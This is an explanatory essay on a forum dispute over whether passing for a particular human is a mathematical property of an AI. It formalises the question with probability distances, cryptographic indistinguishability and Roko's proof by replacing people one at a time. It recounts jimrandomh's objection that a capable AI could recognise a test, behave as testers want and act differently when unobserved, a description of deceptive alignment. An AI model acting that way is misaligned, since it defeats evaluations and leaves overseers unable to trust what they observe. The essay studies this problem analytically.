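# Is Passing for a Human a Mathematical Property of a System?

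## A dispute about AI copies of people

A machine passes for a human when an observer who sees only its behaviour cannot tell it from a person. Alan Turing built a test around this idea in 1950, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued ever since about what a pass would prove. Users of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of advanced AI, have debated a less familiar question, which is what sort of fact it is that a machine passes. A writer who posts as Roko claimed that "statistically passing for a particular human" is a mathematical property, which an AI has or lacks as a building has its centre of mass. His critics answered that a test is useless if nobody can run it in time.

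The claim appears in the comments under Roko's post *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, which argues that if machines can imitate people perfectly, aligned AI (roughly, AI that does what people want of it) must be possible. Most of the opposition came from a developer of the site who writes as jimrandomh. The page *All of jimrandomh's Comments + Replies* has his side of the exchange, with Roko's answers. The exchange probably took place in the weeks around New Year 2025, because Roko's post mentions COCONUT, a reasoning method published in December 2024, and jimrandomh's comments come before his remarks on Stargate, the American data-centre project of January 2025.

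### Turing's game and the strong form

Turing's paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with a parlour game. An interrogator in a separate room from a man and a woman tries to tell from their typed answers which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He proposed this question as a replacement for whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. This was a modest forecast, because guessing gives 50 per cent and a machine could meet it even if interrogators identified it correctly more often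 than not.

Other writers had already connected the game with alignment. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) uses the term "behavioral alignment" for the requirement that a machine behave indistinguishably from a human. Moral behaviour is only part of behaviour, so aligning a machine's values is a special case of this requirement. The paper credits that observation to earlier authors, who later proposed a Moral Turing Test.

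Roko's version of the Turing test is far more demanding than Turing's. Its "strong form" is the assumption that for any human H there exists a thinking machine, m(H), such that no detector below a stated computing limit can statistically tell H from m(H) by the information they output. The machine has to pass for one particular person, the target, and not just for a human being. The detector can be any combination of people and machines, and its limit is 10^30 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations per second would take about 32,000 years to reach that limit. When Roko cross-posted *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* to the Effective Altruism Forum, the limit was 10^35, a hundred thousand times higher. Roko describes both limits as "very large, but not astronomical" and doesn't explain the choice of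 either. The exact figure evidently mattered little to Roko, who wanted a detector much better than any human judge.

The comparison also runs far longer than five minutes. Roko imagines many copies of the person living through, say, a year, some starting out sleepy, others slightly tipsy, surprised, energetic or distracted. He also imagines a similar collection of copies of the machine. The detector has to find a difference between the two collections.

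"Statistically" here refers to a probability distribution over responses, which lists every possible response with its probability. Suppose a friend asks a woman called Ana to help him move house on Saturday. If he asked a hundred copies of Ana, alike except for small things such as how well they slept, perhaps 60 would agree, 30 would ask how long it will take, and 10 would say they were busy. The distribution depends on the condition, meaning everything Ana has received up to that moment. If the friend had insulted her last week, fewer copies would agree. A language model literally has such a distribution, because it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it then usually draws one at random.

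To pass for Ana, a machine must give each answer with nearly the same probability as Ana does, in every condition that counts. One convincing reply is therefore weak evidence that it passes. A machine that always agreed to help would give Ana's most likely answer every time, but it would still fail because she sometimes says no.

### How the argument went

jimrandomh's first objection concerned behaviour under observation. An AI smarter than a human, he wrote, will work out that it is in some sort of test and will act as the testers want, so that it can do what it wants later. This reasoning is open to an AI with humanlike goals as much as to one with alien goals. If the test happens to be a Turing test, the AI will pass it. He also doubted that anyone could build a test environment that a clever agent, free to explore it for a long time, would mistake for the real world.

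Roko called this irrelevant. He argued that all that matters is whether the AI is a close enough replica of its human, and that it fails if it does something its human would not do. Some people would play along with the testers, so a replica of such a person should too.

jimrandomh tried again. An AI that looks indistinguishable from a human need not stay that way when nobody is looking. If it came out of anything like today's training methods, he thought the likelier explanation was deceptive alignment, the field's term for an AI that behaves well for strategic reasons while it has other goals. Roko answered that such an AI had failed the Turing test "because you successfully distinguished it from a human". He concluded that jimrandomh must think it impossible to make an AI that passes. Roko considered this position wrong but consistent, and he offered a stronger variant of it: such AIs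 can exist, but no technique that people have or ever will have can produce them.

The reply is odd because nobody has distinguished anything in the situation that jimrandomh described. The AI took the test, the testers believed what they saw, and the difference shows only later, if anyone can notice it. The suspicion that one way of making AIs produces impostors also doesn't imply that no AI could ever pass.

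When pressed on this, Roko changed the wording so that an AI fails if it cannot act as the human would under all circumstances, including when no one is watching and when acting differently would benefit it. Under this version, an AI can fail without anyone catching it. The new test also seems stricter than the one in the post, which refers to about a year of life and "run-of-the-mill" starting conditions.

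jimrandomh accused Roko of playing word games with the notion of a Turing test, objecting that a test is "something you do before it matters". If a bank hires a teller because he passed a trustworthiness test, and he then steals its money, it doesn't help the bank to declare afterwards that he failed.

Roko then claimed that passing is "a purely mathematical criterion", like the centre of mass of a building or Planck's constant, a fixed quantity in physics, and not something that one does. In his view, a given AI either statistically passes for a particular human or does not, and an AI that does not pass in even one circumstance fails to meet the criterion. He also rejected the charge that he was playing word games. He said that his argument was a theorem that rested on assumptions, and that a theorem needs its concepts even where nobody has explained how to measure them in a given case.

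Another participant asked what use the concept was. If the true Turing test is whether the AI kills us once it has the chance, the participant objected, Roko seemed to be saying only that aligned AI is aligned AI. Roko disagreed, replying that a human might also kill you given the chance, and that the copy must be exactly as likely to do so as the human. He said the criterion is useful because history shows what happens when millions of humans live together, so we know roughly what to expect of AIs that would act as humans do in all circumstances.

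This answers the charge of circularity, but meeting the criterion does not by itself guarantee safety. A faithful copy of a violent man is violent, and a gentler machine would fail to pass for him. Roko connects the criterion to safety with a definition and a proof. The definition counts an AI as aligned if it gives the same distribution of outcomes as the continuation of present human government would. In the proof, copies replace people one at a time. Someone who accepts both still has no way to identify the AIs that meet the criterion, which is what jimrandomh had been asking about from the start.

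### Three claims under one name

Much of the quarrel comes from the use of "passing the Turing test" for three different claims:

- A machine copy of each person could exist.
- The AI in front of us is such a copy.
- Someone can find out that it is, before anything important depends on the answer.

None of these follows from the one above it. Copies of Ana might be possible even if the machine on the desk is a poor copy, and that machine might be an excellent copy even if nobody can show that it is.

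Roko argues that copies of people are possible because of computationalism, the view that what the brain does is a kind of computation. He writes that the heart is a pump and the brain is a computer. In his argument, the brain computes some function that has a mathematical form, so other hardware can carry out the same function, and then no test can tell the two apart. He grants that brains are noisy but says they must correct most of their noise, or people could not think long, coherent thoughts.

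Several of his readers partly agreed. One thought it possible to make a machine that imitates a given human so well that he could not tell them apart, "maybe forever", but saw no sign that anyone was close to doing it or knew how. Roko asked what the obstacle could be when OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, already performed at the level of the top one per cent of humans on most short tasks. That figure is his own estimate of skill, but a copy of Ana has to reproduce her errors, habits and bad moods, and excellent test results are not evidence that a machine can do that. The first reader made a related point, that o1's developers had not planned in advance exactly what it would be good and bad at, whereas anyone copying a human would have to attend to a great many details. Given the size of the detector's budget, another commenter put the chance of an AI passing the strong form below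 one per cent, at least without help from an existing superintelligence.

Whether a given AI is a copy is a separate question. "The AI" here must mean the whole system, including its instructions, tools, settings and underlying model, since changing any of these can change what it does. jimrandomh worried about impostors, but a system can also fail to be a copy without any deceit. One commenter suggested that an AI might act just like a human in situations that resemble its training data and diverge from human behaviour elsewhere. Roko replied that unfamiliar inputs will not produce different outputs if the underlying function is the same. That is true, but the commenter doubted that the function is the same. Roko also argued that learning algorithms with enough data and a preference for simple solutions will converge on the function that the brain uses. This is a prediction about training,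 and the definition of passing does not support it.

The critics cared most about whether anyone can find out if a system has this property, but the dispute addressed that question least directly. A commenter accepted Roko's view that the inner workings of a clone do not matter if it behaves indistinguishably from its human, but asked how long that would last, since nobody can guarantee that the AI will not stop. Roko agreed, conceding that good behaviour so far does not guarantee good behaviour later. He then argued that the smallest model able to mimic a human would leave no room for exotic behaviour, an argument that relies on how the system is built.

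jimrandomh doubted that a test could reveal whether a given AI was a copy, but Roko mistakenly took him to deny that copies could exist. Roko had separated these claims in his own post. He wrote that the assumption is only that accurate copies exist, and that building and validating them "may follow some different and more practical path", which is what his critics wanted to hear about.

### A criterion and a test for it

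A criterion, in the sense that Roko needs, is a condition that a thing meets or fails whether or not anyone checks. A test is a procedure for getting evidence about whether the thing meets it. For example, a whole number above 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it, and every such number is either prime or not, even if it is too long for anyone to have written down. Trying every possible divisor of a very long number would take far too much time, so mathematicians have devised quicker tests. One of the oldest, which goes back to Pierre de Fermat, involves raising some other number to a certain power and looking at the remainder after a division. A prime always gives the right remainder, but 561, which is not prime because it equals 3 × 11 × 17, also gives the right remainder for every starting number that shares no factor with it.

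Roko is right that an AI that behaves like Ana during a test and unlike her afterwards did not meet the criterion during the test either, just as 561 was not prime before somebody factored it. Signs that a test is under way are part of the condition, and the criterion covers conditions both with and without them. The AI need not have changed between the two. It had one set of probabilities for the laboratory and another for the world outside, and the testers saw only the first.

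jimrandomh is right too, because someone who has to decide today whether to rely on the system has only the test results and whatever else is known about it. For him the case is worse than Fermat's. The number 561 has the same factors whether or not a mathematician is examining it, whereas an AI that recognises a test may behave differently because of it, and then even a long run of good results may say very little about what it does elsewhere.

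## Passing for a person as a distance between probability distributions

Suppose a friend asks Ana for help on Saturday and wants a yes or no. Copies of Ana say yes 60 per cent of the time, and a machine that imitates her says yes 55 per cent of the time. Deciding whether the machine passes for Ana first requires a measure of how far apart the two distributions of answers are. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1.

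### From one answer to a thousand

Write T(r | c) for the probability that the target, Ana, gives response r under condition c, and S(r | c) for the probability that the system gives it. Under that condition, the total variation distance between them is

½ Σ |S(r | c) − T(r | c)|

where the sum (Σ) runs over every possible response r. For each response, one takes the gap between the two probabilities, then adds up the gaps and halves the total. Halving corrects for double counting, since a machine that says yes less often than Ana must say no more often. In the example both gaps are 0.05, so the distance is 0.05. Identical probabilities give a distance of 0. A distance of 1 means that the system never gives any response that the target might give.

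The distance limits every detector, however good. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on software that tries to recognise AI-written text, derives the limit. Suppose that Ana and the machine are equally likely to have answered, and that the detector knows both sets of probabilities exactly. Its best rule is to name whichever of the two was more likely to give the answer it saw, which means Ana after a yes and the machine after a no. It errs when the machine says yes (half of 55 per cent of cases) and when Ana says no (half of 40 per cent), which comes to 47.5 per cent. In general, the smallest possible error rate is

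½ (1 − distance)

so the best detector here is right 52.5 per cent of the time. Its advantage, 0.025, is half the distance. Better software can bring a detector closer to this limit but never past it, because the answer contains no further information about who gave it.

A machine that always says yes is at distance 0.4 from Ana, and the best detector is right 70 per cent of the time. Turing's forecast used the same figure, but for average interrogators. If an average interrogator is right 70 per cent of the time, the distance is at least 0.4 and may be far larger.

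The detector becomes much more accurate with more answers. Given 10 independent answers from the same source, the best detector is right about 56 per cent of the time. With 100 it is right about 69 per cent of the time, and with about 1,050 it reaches 95 per cent. It only has to count the yeses. Out of 1,050 answers, Ana gives 630 yeses on average and the machine about 578, and each total typically differs from its average by about 16, so a detector that names Ana whenever it counts 604 yeses or more is seldom wrong. Halving the gap between Ana's and the machine's rates of saying yes quadruples the number of answers the detector needs for the same accuracy. If the machine said yes 59.5 per cent of the time, the detector would need about 100,000 answers to reach 95 per cent.

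The same machine is therefore 0.05 away from Ana over one answer and about 0.9 away over 1,050 answers. A tolerance means little unless we know how much behaviour it covers. Suppose Ana made 10,000 decisions of this kind in a year. A machine would have to match her rate of saying yes to within about 0.06 of a percentage point to keep the best detector to 52.5 per cent accuracy over the whole year.

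These figures assume independent answers. A single Ana could not give them, because she would remember the question, but Roko's collections of copies could. Schnell points out that extra evidence cannot make the best detector worse, but does not always make it better. A thousand answers that repeat the first provide no more evidence than the first alone. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues for repeating whole conversations too. The interrogator has to pick one player as the machine in each round, even if both are people, so one verdict is weak evidence.

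### Average, worst case and limited computing power

The distance so far has been measured under only one condition, but a person meets a great many. One way to combine them is to average the distances, weighting each condition by how often it occurs. A stricter way is to require the largest distance under any condition to be within the tolerance.

The average and worst-case distances can be very different. If a machine is identical to Ana under 99.9 per cent of conditions and wholly different under the rest, its average distance from her is 0.001 and its worst-case distance is 1. A detector that gets one response under a randomly drawn condition is right at most 50.05 per cent of the time, while one that can deliberately create a condition where the two differ is always right.

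It therefore matters who chooses the conditions. Software that inspects a finished essay can only examine the text it is given, whereas Turing's interrogator can follow up a strange answer. Schnell describes this with questioning strategies, which are rules for choosing each question based on the exchange so far. Each strategy produces one distribution of transcripts for the person and another for the machine. The best interrogator uses the strategy that maximizes the distance between them, and the error formula then applies to that distance. But an interrogator cannot easily create the condition that worried jimrandomh, in which the AI has good reason to think that nobody is checking, because someone is always asking questions.

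The average and the worst-case distance both assume detectors with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers usually use a weaker requirement called computational indistinguishability, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, and independently Andrew Yao, developed in the early 1980s. Two sources meet it if no detector with feasible computing power has more than a negligible advantage in telling them apart.

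The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that look random. With a 128-bit seed and a million-bit output, it can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, so its distance from true randomness is almost exactly 1. A detector with unlimited time could run the generator on every seed and check whether any of them produces the string it was given. But there are about 3 × 10^38 seeds, and a detector limited to Roko's budget of 10^30 operations, or the 10^35 in his other version, could try only a tiny fraction of them. Cryptographers know of no practical way to detect the output of a good generator, although nobody has proved that none exists.

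In *What is Intelligence?*, Mitropolsky (2026) explains why this is good enough in practice. Pseudorandom numbers can replace random ones in encryption, learning or any other feasible task, because the results must also be indistinguishable. If the results differed noticeably, one could use the task to tell the two kinds of numbers apart. *Pseudointelligence* (2023) applies the same reasoning to language models, starting with the example of a coin toss between two players. The toss is random enough if the player calling it can only watch the coin, but useless if he has the means to predict how it will land. On this view, claims about a model's intelligence have to name the evaluator and the capabilities in question.

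Language models give a reason to prefer the computational version. The software that picks their words generally uses a pseudorandom generator. With a 64-bit seed, a model can give at most 2^64 different replies under any one condition, however long the replies are, while a person might write any of a vastly larger number of long texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues objected along these lines that pseudorandomness makes the distribution of AI text very different from that of human text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves in reply that detectors running in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation, gain only a negligible advantage from the pseudorandomness. If the test were exact distance over long texts, almost every language model would fail because of how its software generates random numbers, which has no bearing on whether it behaves like Ana.

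### The post and the comments ask for different things

*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* uses both an average and a limit on computing power. Its detector compares collections of copies over about a year of ordinary life, so conditions that never come up in such a year don't count, and rare ones count for little.

The post's definition may be even weaker than an average of distances, because the detector uses only outputs. Suppose rested copies of Ana say yes 80 per cent of the time, sleepy copies 40 per cent, and half the copies are sleepy. A machine has these two rates swapped. Ana's copies and the machine both say yes 60 per cent of the time overall. The distance is 0.4 in each condition, yet a detector given only the answers finds no difference between the two collections. A year of output would probably reveal the swap in other ways, but the definition doesn't specify whether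 the detector is given the starting conditions.

The wording in Roko's comments covers all circumstances and allows no exception, so it is the worst-case version with a tolerance of zero. It no longer includes a year or a computing limit.

A machine might match Ana except under one condition, which arises once in a million decisions and makes it do something she never would. This machine fails the criterion in the comments outright. Under the criterion in the post, the result depends on how much data the detector gets. One copy making 10,000 decisions in a year has about a 1 per cent chance of meeting the condition, so a detector given only that copy's decisions is right at most 50.5 per cent of the time. Among a thousand copies, at least one will almost certainly meet it. Roko doesn't say how large the collections are. jimrandomh had this kind of machine in mind, and Roko's reply that it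 "failed" is reliably true only under the criterion in the comments.

The post doesn't specify a tolerance either, but its computing limit implies one. A detector limited to 10^30 operations can read at most 10^30 answers. With that many answers, it could detect a difference in Ana's rate of saying yes as small as about 1.6 × 10^-15 with 95 per cent accuracy. Reading an answer takes far more than one operation, so the smallest detectable difference would be larger, but probably still much smaller than anything Ana's friends would care about.

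### The definitions of Mitropolsky and colleagues

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions precise enough to compare with Roko's. It defines an agent as any procedure that uses randomness and exchanges messages in turn. In its generalized Turing test of A against B, an instance of B is the detector. The detector isn't told whether its partner is another B or an A instructed to imitate B, and each is equally likely. After asking as many questions as it likes, it outputs 1 if it believes its partner is a B and 0 if it does not. A passes at tolerance ε if the detector is right with probability at most ½ + ε. If the real Ana were the detector and could ask only about Saturday, the 55 per cent machine would pass at a tolerance of 0.03. At 0.02, it would fail if she used the best rule.

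This definition puts no lower limit on B's success. If B took the imitator for a B and the real B for an imitator 90 per cent of the time, A would pass easily, yet anyone could tell them apart 90 per cent of the time by reversing B's verdicts. *Normality and the Turing Test* stresses that Turing's test concerns indistinguishability, not misidentification, and by that standard A has failed. The formula ½ (1 − distance) avoids the problem because it is based on the best possible detector, and reversing B's verdicts gives a better detector than B.

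In what Mitropolsky and colleagues call the universal Turing test, any third agent can be the detector instead of B. They also define a stronger relation, statistical imitation, which involves no particular detector. It requires A's outputs to have nearly the same distribution as B's, within a total variation distance of ε/2, over any distribution of contexts, where a context is the text an agent has received so far. This includes the distribution that puts all its weight on the single worst context, so statistical imitation is the worst-case version. In comments, Roko asks for this version with ε set to zero.

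Mitropolsky and colleagues call this a very strong requirement and write that "there is no good way to test it", since there may be infinitely many contexts to compare. In their game, which they also tried on nine language models, the detector's questions create the contexts. They add that requiring that no detector at all can tell the system from a person gives statistical imitation. With a tolerance of zero, the two requirements are equivalent for every context a conversation can reach. With a larger tolerance they differ, because small differences between single replies add up over a long conversation, as they did over Ana's 1,050 answers.

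The stronger relation has simpler mathematics because distances add. If A is within 0.05 of B under every condition and B is within 0.05 of C, then A is within 0.10 of C. The game doesn't guarantee anything similar: even if B can't tell A from itself and C can't tell B from itself, C may still be able to tell A from itself. To get a similar result, Mitropolsky and colleagues have to assume, among other things, that B when acting as detector sometimes tells its partner to imitate C and then questions it as C would. If B does this in only a tenth of its games, an overall advantage of 0.01 may correspond to an advantage of 0.1 in those games, so the bound in their theorem is correspondingly looser.

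In their simplest example, A lacks knowledge that B has. Every instance of B has a password stored in its configuration, and B as detector asks for it. An A without the password fails, however well it otherwise imitates B. If A is allowed to talk to a B before the game starts, it can ask for the password and then imitate B perfectly. The password can also make the worst-case distance large while the average distance stays small, since the request for it might be one question among billions. Things that only a person and their friends know work like passwords too, so a copy of Ana without her memories would fail in the same way.

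More rounds of questions normally help the detector, so Mitropolsky and colleagues also propose letting the permitted advantage grow with the number of rounds. A similar rule would suit Roko's year of life better than a single tolerance.

### Earlier formalisations and what they fix

Mathematical versions of the test go back at least to 1995. Schnell notes that Bradford and Wollowski treated it that year as an interactive proof, a formal exchange in which one party tries to convince another by answering questions. Chutchev's *A Formalization of the Turing Test* (2010) models the machine, and usually the person and interrogator, as Turing machines, idealised computers that give one fixed answer to each sequence of questions. Two such machines are alike if they always give the same answers. This scheme cannot represent a rate of 60 per cent, and the paper covers random answers only in an appendix.

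Some of Chutchev's results nevertheless bear on Roko's claims. If the person's answers follow an algorithm, a machine running that algorithm passes, which is close to Roko's argument from computationalism. If the interrogator is an algorithm as well, some machine can pass while ignoring the questions, by reciting answers to those this interrogator is bound to ask. Although such a machine exists, no general procedure can construct it from descriptions of the interrogator and the person.

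Helm, Priebe and Yang (2023), in *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models*, come closest to a full list of what has to be fixed. Their definition has six ingredients: the range of content, the human distribution, the share of content that comes from machines, the cost of each kind of mistake, the way the detector summarises what it sees, and the set of detectors allowed. A machine is "τ-undetectable" if

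1 − (error of the best allowed detector ÷ error of chance guessing) ≤ τ

For Ana and the machine, this is 1 − 0.475 ÷ 0.5, or 0.05, which is again the total variation distance. The two values are sure to match only if Ana and the machine are equally likely to be the source, both kinds of error count equally, and the set of detectors includes the best one. A detector given only a summary of the text, such as how predictable the wording is on average, can't do better than the best detector given the full text.

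The formula can give misleading scores when human and machine content are not equally likely. Suppose that 90 per cent of the content comes from machines. Chance guessing, as Helm and colleagues define it, then means answering "machine" at random 90 per cent of the time, which is wrong in 18 per cent of cases. A detector that always answers "machine" is wrong in only 10 per cent. Even a perfect copy would therefore score 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.18, about 0.44, and look easy to detect. This is a good reason to define passing with equal odds, as Mitropolsky and colleagues do.

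Helm and colleagues wanted to remove the vagueness from contests such as the Loebner Prize, which ended in 2020 without awarding its $100,000 grand prize for a machine that convinced more than half the judges. They imagine a statistical successor to the prize, awarded to a machine with a small enough τ over a large enough range of content.

The definitions can be compared by what they settle:

| Definition | Target | Conditions | Detectors | Tolerance |
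|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's post | One particular human | About a year of life from ordinary starting points | People and machines with up to 10^30 operations, or 10^35 in the cross-post | Not stated |
| Roko's comments | One particular human | All circumstances | Not stated | Apparently zero |
| Generalized Turing test (Mitropolsky and colleagues) | Agent B | Whatever B asks | B | ε |
| Statistical imitation (Mitropolsky and colleagues) | Agent B | Every context | None needed | ε/2 in total variation distance |
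| τ-undetectability (Helm and colleagues) | A person, a group or a way of producing content | A stated range of content | A stated set | τ |

Once the target, conditions, detectors and tolerance are fixed, a system either meets the criterion or does not. To that extent, Roko is right to call the criterion mathematical. He fixes the target, assuming that a person has definite response probabilities. His conditions change between the post and the comments, and he doesn't discuss tolerance beyond asking for equal probabilities.

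A tolerance of zero would be definite, but it would fail a machine that said yes 59.9999 per cent of the time. The formula doesn't determine a better value, because total variation distance treats all responses alike. Suppose a machine matches Ana except that, one time in a thousand, it says yes to her friend when she would have said no. Its distance from her is 0.001. If the machine instead agrees to help and then steals his furniture, one time in a thousand when she would have said yes, the distance is the same.

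## Replacing people one at a time: what the criterion is meant to prove

How small the tolerance should be depends on what the criterion is for, and Roko wants to use it in a proof. He argues that if every person has a copy that passes for them, a government of copies would run the world just as people would have. This is his full answer to the participant who asked what use the concept was.

### Two definitions of friendly AI

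*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* defines "friendly" AI, which Roko treats as another name for aligned AI, in two ways. Under the first definition, an AI is friendly if it gives us the same distribution of outcomes as continuing the current system of human government would. If that system has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a major war this century, a friendly AI must have the same chance of leading to one.

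The second definition uses a utility function, a rule that scores each possible state of the world. An AI is friendly relative to a utility function U if its scores have the same distribution as those of the best possible human team. The team can have up to 10 billion members, who need not be people alive today, and has roughly the material resources of today's Earth. U can be any utility function, and an AI that is friendly relative to a cruel one is cruel. Taken literally, the definition also excludes an AI that outscores the team, though Roko would presumably not object to one.

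### The proof, step by step

The proof for the first definition begins with the most accurate possible copy of each person on Earth. The copy of the US president takes the president's place, and everyone else stays where they are. If this changed the world in a statistically detectable way, for instance by making a war more likely, the rest of the world would work as a detector. The course of events would be evidence of whether the president or the copy was in office. But under the strong form of the Turing test, no permitted detector can tell them apart, so the replacement makes no detectable difference. The same reasoning applies to the next officeholder, and so on until copies have replaced everyone with any formal or informal control over the world.

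For the second definition, Roko imagines the best possible team for U and replaces its members in the same way.

The argument has four premises:

1. Every person has a copy that passes the strong form.
2. The rest of the world, used as a detector, stays within the computing limit.
3. Differences too small to detect at each step are still small after all the steps.
4. A world with the same distribution of outcomes as human government, or as the best human team, is good enough to call friendly.

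Roko adds that nobody would have to lose their place, because we could feed the copies information about the world and have machines carry out their decisions, "via e.g. robotic military and police". But in the proof, a copy takes a person's place unnoticed. People who saw robot police enforcing the orders of machines would react to that, and the real officeholders would still be around. The strong form also compares people and copies over about a year, while a government has to last much longer.

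### Small differences, added eight billion times

Cryptographers call this kind of proof a hybrid argument, a method Kang (2014) sets out in *Hybrid Arguments*. To show that no feasible detector can tell two things apart, they build a chain of intermediate cases between them, show that each is indistinguishable from the next, and add up the differences. Roko's intermediate cases are worlds run partly by people and partly by copies.

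Reyzin (2019), in *Lecture notes on Indistinguishability*, defines two systems as (t, ε)-indistinguishable if, for every detector that runs for at most t steps, the probability of a given verdict differs by at most ε between them. Without the time limit, the smallest such ε is the total variation distance. Barak, in his lecture notes on cryptography, proves that if each of n steps in a chain changes this probability by at most ε, the two ends differ by at most nε. So if the ends differ by more than nε, at least one step must change the probability by more than ε.

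Roko's argument therefore has a standard and valid form, but it proves less than his claim of "exactly the same outcome" unless the tolerance is zero. With a tolerance of 5 per cent per person, the bound on the difference reaches 100 per cent after 20 replacements and so guarantees nothing. The real difference may be smaller. For example, if each of the 20 copies independently had a 5 per cent chance of starting a war that its original would not have started, the chance of at least one such war would be 64 per cent.

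In cryptography the sum usually stays negligible because lengthening the secret key shrinks each difference much faster than it adds steps. Replacing people involves no such key, so to keep 8 billion replacements within a total of 1 per cent, each copy must be within 0.01 ÷ (8 × 10^9), or 1.25 × 10^-12, of its original. Replacing only 10,000 officials would relax this to one in a million. Even a total of 1 per cent could allow a much higher risk of disaster. If human government had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation in some period, a government of copies could have a 1.1 per cent chance and still meet the limit.

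Checking a tolerance of 1.25 × 10^-12 would take between about 4 × 10^11 and 6 × 10^23 trials, give or take a constant factor. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, state the general rule that the number of trials is roughly 1 divided by the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions. When the total variation distance is d, the squared Hellinger distance lies between d² and 2d.

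The easiest differences to find are acts that the original would never commit. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) works through a case in which an event has probability 0 under one distribution and ε under the other, and about 1/ε trials are enough to tell the two apart. If Ana would never commit murder and her copy would do so in one year out of 800 billion, a detector would need about 1.8 × 10^12 trials to be right 95 per cent of the time. Detecting a shift of the same size in how often she says yes to her friend would take about 1.7 × 10^24 trials. If the tolerance covers a year of behaviour, each trial is a year of the copy's life. Even the smaller number is more than the total years that everyone now alive would live through in two centuries.

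### Whether the rest of the world fits the computing limit

Reyzin also proves that if two systems are (t, ε)-indistinguishable and another program processes their outputs in s steps, the results are (t − s, ε)-indistinguishable. In Roko's proof, the rest of the world is that program, because it turns a president's orders into a year of history. The lemma gives no guarantee if the world runs for more than t steps.

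The size of that computation depends on how much a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating it. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second plausible as enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required below 10 per cent. He warns that the science is far from settled and that the numbers should be "held lightly". Multiplying by 8 billion people and about 31.5 million seconds gives the following totals for a year:

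| Operations per second per brain | Humanity in a year | Within 10^30 (LessWrong)? | Within 10^35 (Effective Altruism Forum)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2.5 × 10^30 | No | Yes |
| 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^32 | No | Yes |
| 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^34 | No | Yes |
| 10^21 | 2.5 × 10^38 | No | No |

The LessWrong limit is too low across Carlsmith's whole range of estimates, even without counting computers, weather or anything else that shapes events. At 10^15 operations per second per brain, it would cover all human brains for about 35 hours. The limit in the cross-post is high enough unless brains need far more computing than Carlsmith expects.

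The higher limit still doesn't complete the proof, because Roko states no tolerance. A detector limited to 10^35 operations could rerun the world's year about 400 times. It could then reliably notice a disaster that people would never cause only if the copy caused it with a probability of about 0.6 per cent or more. If the strong form excludes only the differences a detector could find within that limit, differences just below that size could add up to 100 per cent after about 175 replacements. Finding a difference of 1.25 × 10^-12 by rerunning the world would take at least 4.6 × 10^44 operations. Roko could repair the proof by writing that tolerance into his assumption, since the lemma would then need only one run of the world, but the assumption would be correspondingly harder to believe.

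Roko foresaw the complaint that simulating the entire world is overkill for a detector, and replied that one could probably pare it down to "a local interface around each person/AI", though the proof would be less clean. This works if the criterion is total variation distance in every condition, the stricter version from his comments, which puts no computing limit on the detector. A president affects the world only through what he says and does, so if the copy's words and actions have the same distribution, whatever follows from them does too. The criterion in Roko's post does limit the detector's computing, so a copy's speeches could contain a pattern that takes 10^31 operations to find, and a world with 2.5 × 10^32 operations a year could in principle find it and react. A realistic case is hard to think of, because people don't devote their brains to searching speeches for hidden codes,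 so this gap in the proof gives little reason to expect the copies to misbehave.

### A theorem about a working imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a related result about an imitator that researchers can specify, a machine that learns to act as a person would in a world that never restarts. The machine keeps a set of models of the person and weights them by how well they have predicted her so far. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives that action. Suppose one of two leading models gives Ana a 60 per cent chance of saying yes and the other gives her 50 per cent. The machine then says yes in 50 per cent of cases, says no in 40 per cent and asks Ana in the remaining 10 per cent.

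Cohen and his co-authors prove an upper bound on the probability of an event when the machine acts, if that event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout. The machine also asks for help less and less often. In a toy simulation, it picked restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked the human agent for help about 490 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

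This theorem needs two conditions that are missing from Roko's proof. The person's true way of choosing has to be one of the candidates the machine considers, and the person has to stay available, since training never entirely ends. The second condition would fail in a world where copies had replaced everyone.

Cohen and colleagues also describe an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. If an imitator errs at a rate of ε per action in the situations that the person gets into, its errors over T actions can grow as T²ε. For example, a copy of Ana that errs once in a million decisions has about a 1 per cent chance of erring during 10,000 decisions. But one mistake may put it in a situation that Ana would never have got into, where it may get every later decision wrong, so the bound on its expected number of errors is 100 rather than 0.01. Similarly, in a society of copies, a copy that behaves like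 its original among humans may not do so when most of its colleagues are copies too, so the strong form has to hold there as well.

### Objections to a government of copies

The participant who summed up Roko's position as "aligned AI = aligned AI" was too harsh. Passing is a relation between one system and one person, whereas friendliness, as Roko defines it, concerns what happens to the world. Roko needs the whole chain of replacements to get from passing to friendliness, and the chain can fail. The proof would also justify Roko in applying the lessons of human history to copies, but only as long as the copies live much as humans have lived, and not, say, a thousand times faster.

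The definition of friendliness is also circular. Roko counts whatever human government would have produced as friendly, so if human government is heading for disaster, a friendly AI is too.

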